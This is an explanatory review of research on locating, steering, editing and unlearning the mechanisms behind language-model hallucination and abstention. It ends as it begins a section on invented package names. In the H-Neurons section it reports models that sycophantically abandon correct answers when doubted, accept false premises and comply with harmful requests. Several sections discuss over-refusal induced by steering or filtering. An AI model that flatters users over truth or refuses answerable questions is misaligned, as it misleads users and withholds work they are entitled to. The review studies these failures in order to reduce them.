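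## Can the tendency to hallucinate be found in a few neurons and switched off?

A model that declines only when it lacks the answer needs some internal signal of what it knows. Researchers have found such signals in several models and can make a model answer more or less often by altering them. There is much weaker evidence that a few neurons cause false answers, or that switching them off would make a model more truthful.

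Nearly all of these experiments change a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the intervention does, unlike the effect of a permanent edit to a stored fact.

### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal of knowledge in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked it about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

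They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. Some features separated the two groups well for all four kinds of name. One responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and made-up song "Turquoise Submarine".

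To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, a method called steering:

x_new = x + αd

Here x is the activation vector, d the feature's direction and α the strength. Without steering, the smaller Gemma chat model declined to answer some of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them. When the known-name feature was strengthened instead, refusals became slightly rarer, and the model invented details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The steering was also very strong, with the added vector about twice as long as the activation vector.

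The dictionary came from the base model, yet its features changed how the chat model behaved. This suggests that pretraining already produces a signal of familiarity and that post-training connects it to declining to answer. The signal also affects recall, because the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name by attending to it attend less when the unknown-name feature is strong, even if the name is famous. Steering could therefore cause over-refusal, making the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

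### Claude's default refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. As an assistant, the model replied that it had no record of him, but it answered pickleball when it was continuing a text, as a base model does.

In the assistant format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features for known people and known answers suppress it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates those suppressing features, and the model answers "basketball" instead of declining. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

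The mechanism can fail because the model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

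A signal based on familiarity can favour answering a question about an arbitrary fact even when the model can only guess. For example, a person's name may appear in thousands of documents, none of which gives their birthday.

The Claude experiments used single prompts, so they don't measure rates of abstention, accuracy or calibration. They also explain only part of the behaviour. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

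### Declining more often, or more accurately

A good intervention would make a model decline only the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but steering often also changes how often it declines questions it would get right. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes tests using questions about a supplied passage, some of which the passage did not answer. Steering strongly towards "unanswerable" raised abstention to 96.8 percent on the unanswerable questions and 95.2 percent on the answerable ones. Steering the other way lowered the rates to 19.4 and 2.0 percent.

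*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Gemma 3 27B, which could choose one of several answers or abstain. The steering direction came from comparing questions on which the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining with questions on which it was not. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the accuracy on them gives these results:

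| Steering | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |

Moving from the high-confidence to the low-confidence setting cut false answers by 29.4 points and correct answers by 30.1 points. Under the scoring rule with a stated threshold, this change raises the score only if the threshold is above about 51 percent. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7 to 59.2 percent.

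Steering towards high confidence also made the model more confident in its answers but less accurate on the questions it answered. This makes its answers less well calibrated unless the model was underconfident to begin with.

The direction of the push matters. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions had no effect on abstention in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. How much the chosen directions changed abstention depended on how the researchers had built the question set used to compute them.

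### Searching for hallucination neurons

Steering along a direction changes many neurons at once. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a much smaller set of individual neurons was associated with hallucination. They studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

They first asked each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, never declining to answer. This removed cases where the model was right or wrong by chance. Another model, GPT-4o, then marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

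Next they scored how much each neuron contributed to those words. A neuron in a feed-forward layer produces a number, its activation z_j, which multiplies a fixed vector of weights w_j. The sum of these products over all neurons is the layer's output. Neuron j's score is

CETT_j = ‖z_j w_j‖ / ‖Σ_k z_k w_k‖

which is the length of its own contribution divided by the length of the whole output. Gao and colleagues averaged the scores over the answer words, and separately over the rest of the response.

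The scores went into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted scores. It was trained to distinguish the words of false answers from the words of correct answers and from the surrounding text. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to exactly zero. The "H-Neurons" are the neurons with positive weights, whose activity indicated a false answer.

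The strength of the penalty determined how many neurons remained. Gao and colleagues chose it to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA when the selected neurons were suppressed. The procedure therefore favoured neurons that could be suppressed without greatly reducing the model's performance on TriviaQA.

The selected neurons made up 0.001 to 0.035 percent of the total, or about nine out of 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. On new TriviaQA responses, the classifiers recognised false answers with 70 to 84 percent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions, with 66 to 76 percent accuracy. Results varied more on questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine. The classifier for Llama 3.3 70B reached 97 percent, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B only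 43 percent, below the 51 percent for random neurons.

### What happened when the researchers changed them

Gao and colleagues then multiplied these neurons' activations by factors ranging from 0, which switches them off, to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request.

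All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor rose, though not steadily in every model. The average increase was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user asked for one.

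This is a plausible account of some hallucinations, but none of the four tests counts false answers to ordinary factual questions. In the test with misleading passages, a model even scores better by rejecting the passage, which is one kind of hallucination in the older sense because the answer is unfaithful to the supplied document. Gao and colleagues also report no comparison in which they scale random neurons, and they write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons they identified is not enough for effective control.

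They also argue that the neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the assistant models could still detect false answers in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed the selected neurons less than most others. This is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, but weaker evidence that the neurons already make the base model more likely to comply. Base models' answers are fairly well calibrated on short factual questions, so the models must carry some information about which answers are doubtful. A neuron that only reflected this information would also predict false answers.

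### Attempts to reduce false answers

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* whether these neurons can be used to detect false answers across general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, the average was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same field, but 0.563 when they came from different fields. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than false ones.

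They then switched off the selected neurons in three of the models and asked 200 new questions in each field. The rate of wrong answers rose by 0.0019, or about seven answers in 3,600, which could easily be chance (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activity had no significant effect either.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect, but it was a loss of accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off seven lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 percent. Both drops were statistically significant.

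Cavus and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons have a causal role. But the models gave fewer correct answers, so the result does not show that switching the neurons off reduces hallucination. The researchers also scored refusals as wrong, so some of the lost correct answers may have become refusals and others falsehoods. In Gemma, accuracy fell to 48.2 percent under the random control, which is more than half of the drop seen with the selected neurons. The significance test compared the selected neurons with no intervention, not with that control.

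They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in three Gemma experiments had activity closely correlated with that of neurons outside the selection. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a penalty that favours few neurons keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily. Resampling the training data changed much of the selection, and switching to a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons put mostly different neurons at the top of the ranking.

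Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, reached a similar conclusion about four models answering medical questions. Their classifiers had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86, and those using 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well as those using the best selection. Careful selection helped mainly when a classifier used fewer than about 50 neurons.

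They tried steering with the highest-scoring neurons and with two directions that separated false answers from correct ones. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, none changed correctness significantly more than the controls did. Stronger steering did not help. Some test sets had fewer than 50 false answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the result was the same where false answers were common.

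A more encouraging result comes from invented references. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had Qwen2.5-32B list papers on topics in computer science, and selected separate neurons for errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (the permanent identifiers of papers). Each set had between 30 and 224 neurons out of 1.8 million. The table shows the accuracy of each field when they switched off the neurons selected for it:

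| Field | No intervention | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose by about six points for titles and authors but fell by about as much for venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). But the random neurons were a weak control, because switching them off lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large loss for so few neurons. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons reduced title accuracy to 4.7 percent, but this could be general damage, since there was no random control for amplification.

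### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things after intervening:

| Study | Abstention | Correct answers | Answer calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Nearly 100% on unknown names | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Only refusals of harmful requests, which rose with suppression | Only those abandoned when challenged, which fell with suppression | Not measured |
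| Vaddi and Vaddi | Not counted separately | No significant change | Not measured |
| Cavus and colleagues | Scored as wrong answers | Fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points | Not measured |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Not measured | No significant change | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Not measured | Mixed, from +6.5 to −6.1 points | Not measured |

None of them separately reports accuracy on direct factual questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The accuracy figures combine those questions with ones the model had been getting wrong, so newly correct answers could hide the loss of previously correct ones.

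Much of the disagreement disappears if the neurons affect how readily a model complies with a request but have little effect on which facts it recalls. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a less compliant model can object to the premise or refuse the request. Most of Vaddi and Vaddi's questions instead required a choice among fixed options, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and being less compliant does not give a model a better answer to those. Switching off neurons also cannot supply a fact that the training data lacked, such as a person's birthday.

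References are a more promising target because the training data usually contain them, so a wrong title may be an error of recall. Chen and colleagues also used a much larger model than the three studies that found no benefit, and selected neurons for one kind of error at a time. Their experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

A simple experiment is still missing. Researchers would ask a model factual questions, allow it to say "I don't know", and count correct, false and declined answers with the selected neurons on, with them off, and with random neurons off instead. If false answers turned into refusals while correct answers remained, switching off the selected neurons would be useful. If both turned into refusals at similar rates, it would only be a cruder way to raise the threshold for answering.

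### Using the signal as a warning

A signal that is useless for steering can still help decide when to withhold an answer. In Vankadaru and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 20.8 percent of the medical questions wrongly. Their figures for the classifier make it possible to work out what would happen if a program withheld every answer that the classifier flagged. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

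| Share of false answers caught | Correct answers given | False answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 792 | 208 | 0 |
| 50% | 718 | 104 | 74 |
| 90% | 528 | 21 | 264 |

Catching half of the false answers also blocks about 9 percent of the correct ones, and catching 90 percent blocks a third of the correct ones. The loss grows because the classifier is less and less able to distinguish the remaining false answers from correct ones. Unlike strong steering, this filter doesn't change the model's answers, so it would not make them less accurate, though it would still cause over-refusal.

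The filter would probably work less well for the other three models. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates, so a classifier could score well partly by detecting which dataset a question came from. The medical model Meditron gave false answers to 74 percent of the questions in a medical licensing set, compared with 5 percent in the easiest dataset. Its classifier's AUROC was 0.796 on the pooled data but only 0.582 within the licensing set. Llama's classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.785 within each dataset, but this dropped to 0.543 when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

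## Which falsehoods can be corrected by editing a model's weights?

A model edit is a small change to a model's weights that replaces one stored fact, ideally without changing anything else. Unlike scaling a few neurons, an edit gives the model a specific new answer, so it can correct a falsehood if someone has noticed it and knows the correct answer.

### Locating a fact

The best-known editor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022. They first used causal tracing to find where a network recalls a fact. This method runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the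 saved activations at one position and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information the model needs to recall the fact.

Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about the subject. However, *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a later finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing doesn't show which of these layers is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

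### The rank-one update

ROME treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory. The input at the last token of the subject's name is a key k, which identifies the subject. The output Wk is a value, which carries information about the subject. To change a fact, ROME needs the subject's key k\* and a new value v\*. It gets the key by averaging the layer's input over several texts that mention the subject. It then searches for a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[Subject] is a". The new matrix is

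W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. Of all the matrices that return v\* for k\*, this one changes the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least, measured by total squared distance. The change is one column vector times one row vector, which is what "rank-one" means.

For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

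so a subject whose key overlaps with the edited one moves part of the way with it.

### One edit, from wrong answer to right

Huang and colleagues use the question "Who is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI?" as an example. A model with old training data answers "Ilya Sutskever," but Jakub Pachocki took over the post in 2024.

In a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), let C be the identity matrix, and let OpenAI's key be (2, 1). The layer returns (3, 1), which leads the model to "Sutskever". Suppose the search finds that (1, 3) would lead to "Pachocki". The required shift is (−2, 2), and k\*ᵀk\* is 5, so the formula gives a new matrix with the rows (0.2, 0.6) and (0.8, 1.4). This matrix returns exactly (1, 3) for OpenAI's key.

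A company with the key (−1, 2) still gets (1, 2), because its key is at right angles to OpenAI's. But a company with the key (1, 1) now gets (0.8, 2.2) instead of (2, 1), a shift 60 percent as large as OpenAI's. The model may then make a new mistake about a company the edit wasn't meant to affect. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (2025) links how vulnerable a fact is to other edits with how similar the internal vectors for different relations are and how densely the vectors for the answers are packed.

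### From one fact to thousands

In 2023, Meng and colleagues extended the method to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer). ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly. MEMIT instead balances all the new facts against existing knowledge in one calculation, and spreads the changes over several layers. For one layer the change is

Δ = R Kᵀ(C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

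Each column of K is a new key, and the matching column of R is the desired value for that key minus the value the layer currently returns. C₀ serves the same purpose as C, but it is scaled to set how strongly MEMIT preserves existing outputs.

Another editor, MEND, trains a separate network to compute each weight change. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the outputs for a sample of existing knowledge almost untouched. GRACE keeps the original weights and stores corrections in a codebook, which it uses when a question resembles a stored one.

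### Errors that models really make

Most early tests of editing didn't check whether the model was wrong to begin with. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored between 37 and 61 percent on three common test sets before any edit. They built HalluEditBench from real errors instead. They took 143,557 facts from the database Wikidata, removed questions with more than one right answer, and asked three open models the rest. Each model gave between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 per model, covering 26 topics.

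They then tested seven methods: ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, three kinds of fine-tuning (FT-L, FT-M and LoRA), and in-context editing (ICE), which simply puts the correct fact in the prompt. Each method received five scores:

| Score | Test for the OpenAI example | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The original question | GRACE and ICE did best; FT-M reached only about 60% on two models |
| Generalisation | The same fact reworded, reversed, or as a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question | Only ICE brought more than a slight gain; GRACE made the models worse |
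| Portability | "Where is the Chief Scientist of OpenAI born?" and longer chains | ICE helped slightly; the others mostly made the models worse |
| Locality | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", where the answer should stay the same | Below 40% on two models for every method except FT-M and ICE |
| Robustness | Up to ten rounds of telling the model that it is wrong | ROME and MEMIT held steady on two models; ICE and GRACE were weak |

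FT-M had scored almost 100 percent on the older test sets. The unedited models could also answer some of the generalisation questions after getting the original question wrong, so some of their errors came from the wording of the original question rather than from missing knowledge.

The locality results fit ROME's design. Questions about OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief executive share a subject, so they have nearly the same key, and editing the answer to one can easily change the answer to the other. But the locality score measures only whether an answer stayed the same, so it also falls when a wrong answer becomes right. None of the five scores measures calibration or abstention.

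### Letting the model finish its answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits on questions that each model had got wrong, taken from three widely used question sets. Averaged over three models and up to six editing methods, the edits succeeded 95.6 percent of the time by the usual test, but only 38.9 percent of the time when the model had to write its own answer.

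Much of the gap comes from teacher forcing. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, the model wrote its own answers after a ROME edit. They were right 95.4 percent of the time when the researchers cut them off at the length of the correct answer, and 47.8 percent of the time when the model ended them itself.

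In the second case, the model often gave the inserted answer and then kept generating text. It repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over, or it gave the correct date of April Fools' Day but added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd", so an edit that inserts a true answer can also introduce a new falsehood.

Yang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on GRACE's success on HalluEditBench. GRACE matches questions that are close to the stored one, and the efficacy test repeats the stored question. When Yang and colleagues added task instructions to the prompt, GRACE's score under teacher forcing fell from 99.8 to 41.2 percent.

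### A thousand edits in a row

Developers who correct errors as users report them have to edit the same model again and again. Yang and colleagues simulated this by making 1,000 edits one at a time. These are their results for Llama 2 7B chat when it wrote its own answers:

| Method | Correct after a single edit | Edited questions correct after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers unchanged after 1,000 edits |
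|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

FT-M kept most of its corrections but changed nearly all the unrelated answers. GRACE corrected almost nothing, though it preserved the unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 9.3 percent for the methods other than FT-M, but that average matches their figures only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is below 3 percent.

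The rank-one formula suggests one way the damage can build up. If each of 1,000 edits shifts an unrelated output by 2 percent of a full edit, and the shifts point in unrelated directions, the combined shift is about 63 percent of a full edit. The test also put MEMIT at a disadvantage, because MEMIT works best when it makes all its edits together. But no method that could handle batches got more than 30 percent of 1,000 edits right on Llama 3 8B at any batch size. Yang and colleagues report no measure of calibration or abstention.

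### Confidence in the edited fact

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, did measure answer calibration. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. They edited ten open models with ROME, MEND and IKE, a relative of ICE that also puts the new fact in the prompt. When they repeated the exact wording of the edit, calibration tended to improve. When they reworded the question, ROME raised the error in six of the ten models on one of their two datasets. The table gives five examples. The average confidence follows from their figures for accuracy and for the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

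| Model | ECE before | ECE after ROME | Correct after ROME | Average confidence after ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.038 | 0.157 | 67.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.076 | 0.143 | 67.1% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.127 | 0.143 | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.107 | 0.066 | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.052 | 0.049 | 37.9% | 35.8% |

Where calibration got worse, the models had usually become underconfident. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an edit makes the new answer more likely than its rivals without matching its probability to its accuracy. A program that withholds answers below a set confidence would then withhold many correct ones, a form of over-refusal. IKE raised calibration error in seven of the ten models on the same test without changing any weights, so damage to the weights can't be the whole explanation.

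The new "facts" in this experiment were false, such as Leonardo DiCaprio being a citizen of Syria. The before-and-after comparison is therefore between confidence in true answers and confidence in invented ones. A correction that agrees with the rest of a model's knowledge might behave differently.

Editing a model toward a single answer also works poorly when several answers are reasonable. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) introduces an editor called SoftEdit, which takes a list of answers and the share of people who gave each one. On everyday questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, SoftEdit and ordinary fine-tuning on the most popular answer both produced an acceptable answer 98 percent of the time. But fine-tuning scored 0.48 and SoftEdit 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the spread of human answers. This measure is closer to generative calibration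 than to answer calibration, because it compares the model's probabilities with how often people give each answer. Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, or whether it declined to answer when it should.

### Confidence in everything else

An edit can also make a model's confidence less informative on facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects. Each test included a passage that either agreed with the model's remembered answer or asserted a different one. The measure was

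M = log P(other answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

A value far from zero means the model strongly favours one answer. Anand ranked the decisions by this strength and calculated the error rate as a program accepted more of them, starting with the most confident. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and a rise in AURC means confidence has become a worse guide to which decisions to accept. Anand measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects.

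| Change to the model | MMLU accuracy | ECE | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 0.296 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.5% | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| Cautious fine-tuning (LoRA) | 62.8% | 0.299 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 0.311 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 0.273 | 0.164 |

A developer who monitored only calibration error would have missed the problems caused by two editing methods. Cautious fine-tuning left MMLU accuracy unchanged and barely affected calibration error, but the model's confidence became a much worse guide to whether its decisions were correct. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent. AlphaEdit left the model little better than guessing, yet its calibration error was lower than the unedited model's.

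The AlphaEdit collapse depended on edit order and batch size. With the same edits in another order, MMLU accuracy was 51.8 percent, and with larger batches it was 57.5 percent. MEMIT, which did not cause a collapse in Qwen, reduced the open model Mistral 7B to chance. Edit success stayed at 100 percent throughout, so testing only the edits would not have revealed the damage.

Anand's test comes closest of these to measuring abstention after facts are corrected, but it forces a choice between two answers. It shows that deciding which answers to withhold would be harder for a program. It doesn't measure how often the edited model would say "I don't know" on its own.

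### What an edit can't reach

As Qiu and colleagues point out, existing editors need a correct answer for each error. They are best suited to errors that are known, few and often asked about, such as naming a former office-holder as the current one. Even with a perfect editor, correcting one arbitrary fact doesn't correct another, because the answers are independent. Reasoning errors pose a similar problem, because storing the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" doesn't teach a model to count letters.

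The earlier budget for a million birthdays assumed that insertions had no side effects. In Anand's three MEMIT runs, MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.5 points. Suppose accuracy on all other questions fell by as much, and each of the 1,000 edits corrected a false answer. The edits would raise overall accuracy only if the edited questions made up more than about 2 to 5 percent of what users ask.

A developer who doesn't know the right answer could try to insert a refusal instead, but would still have to list the questions. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) tested replies such as "I don't have any information" on facts about fictitious authors. Editing with ROME left the model unable to answer some questions at all. Removing a fact without replacing it is a task better suited to unlearning.

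### Looking the answer up instead

Like editing, letting a model look facts up requires that someone has recorded the truth, but the developer doesn't first have to find out which facts the model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues found thousands of errors by comparing models' answers with Wikidata. A developer with such a database could let the model consult it directly, which would also cover errors that no test had revealed.

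IKE and ICE approximate this by placing the right fact in the prompt. Hasegawa and colleagues compared IKE with ROME in ten models, using reworded questions from two datasets. On one dataset, IKE was more accurate in all ten models, with 69 to 85 percent correct compared with 38 to 69 percent for ROME. On the other, IKE was more accurate in nine. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, with 42 percent correct after IKE and 88 percent after ROME. But IKE and ICE make the task easier than real lookup, because the researchers supply the relevant fact and no competing ones.

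Anand also tested retrieval with conflicting documents. For each question, the model received one correct document, one outdated one and one that was deliberately misleading. The unedited Qwen model answered 59.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4 percent after 1,000 MEMIT edits and 47.1 percent after cautious fine-tuning. Real searches seldom return such a mixture, but the result suggests that heavy editing can harm a model that also uses retrieval. Editing may still be worthwhile for a few important errors if the developer tests the model on unrelated questions afterwards. For thousands of facts, this evidence favors a database. If the database has no entry for a birthday, the model can take the empty result as a reason to decline to answer.

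## Can unlearning remove falsehoods without the model inventing new ones?

Unlearning is further training that makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs. Unlike an edit, it needs no correct answer, only examples of what the model should stop producing. Researchers developed it mainly to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that unlearning succeeds for this purpose when the model behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted examples, which the paper calls the forget set.

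Unlearning that aims to match a model retrained without certain text suits only some falsehoods. If a model learned a false claim from its training text, a model retrained without that text would probably not make the claim. But if a model guesses a birthday that its training text never mentioned, a retrained model would guess too, because there is no text to delete. To stop such guesses, training has to change the model's habit of answering without support. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that covers both cases. Under this definition, a developer specifies which outputs to suppress and on which questions, and the training should change the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

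### Pushing an answer down

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set. It minimises

L_GA = average of log π(y|x), over the forget set

where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x. This loss has no minimum, because log π falls without limit as π approaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing hard on replies that the model has already stopped giving, and the damage spreads to everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. In one example from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a model that had gone through gradient ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

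Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

Here π₀ is the original model, so r is the share of the reply's original probability that remains. NPO multiplies each example's gradient from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This weight starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to 0.02 once the reply has lost 99 percent of its probability. With β = 0.1 it falls only to 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent.

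Neither loss protects the rest of the model, so researchers usually add a term for examples that the model should keep, called the retain set:

L = L_forget + λ × average of −log π(y|x), over the retain set

The number λ sets the weight of this protection. Another version penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the original model on the retain set. Neither version is reliable. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B chat on private details of fictitious people. Before unlearning, the model gave 98 percent of the details it was supposed to keep. It gave 6 percent after gradient ascent with the retain term above, and 45 percent after NPO with the same term.

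### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies to a question sum to one, so whatever a suppressed falsehood loses, other replies gain. These may be the truth, an abstention or other falsehoods. Let a be the probability of the suppressed falsehood, T that of the truth and A that of abstaining. If training removes the falsehood completely and scales up all other replies in proportion, the total probability of a false answer falls by

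a × (T + A)/(1 − a)

The gain from unlearning a falsehood depends on how much probability the model already assigned to the truth and to abstaining. The table compares a question about who holds an office, where the model has learned both the old and the new name, with a question about a birthday it has never seen.

| Question | Truth | "I don't know" | Suppressed falsehood | Other falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
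| Office-holder, before | 40% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Office-holder, after | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Birthday, before | 0.1% | 20% | 40% | 39.9% |
| Birthday, after | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 66.5% |

For the office-holder, removing a falsehood that had a 50 percent probability lowers the rate of false answers by 40 percentage points. For the birthday, removing one that had a 40 percent probability lowers the rate by only 13 points, because most of that probability moves to other wrong dates.

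Real training doesn't scale the other replies evenly. Li and colleagues found that the probability taken from a suppressed reply tends to move to replies that were already likely, often rewordings of it. They call this the squeezing effect. In their example, a model had learned that an invented author typically writes in English. After NPO cut the probability of the original sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." If the original sentence had been false, the user would still have received the falsehood. Li and colleagues therefore also suppress the model's own most confident replies during training, which makes rewordings less likely but doesn't determine what replaces them.

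### Invented package names

The best evidence that unlearning can reduce hallucination comes from computer code. Programs often depend on packages, which are ready-made software that programmers install by name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for people to install it.

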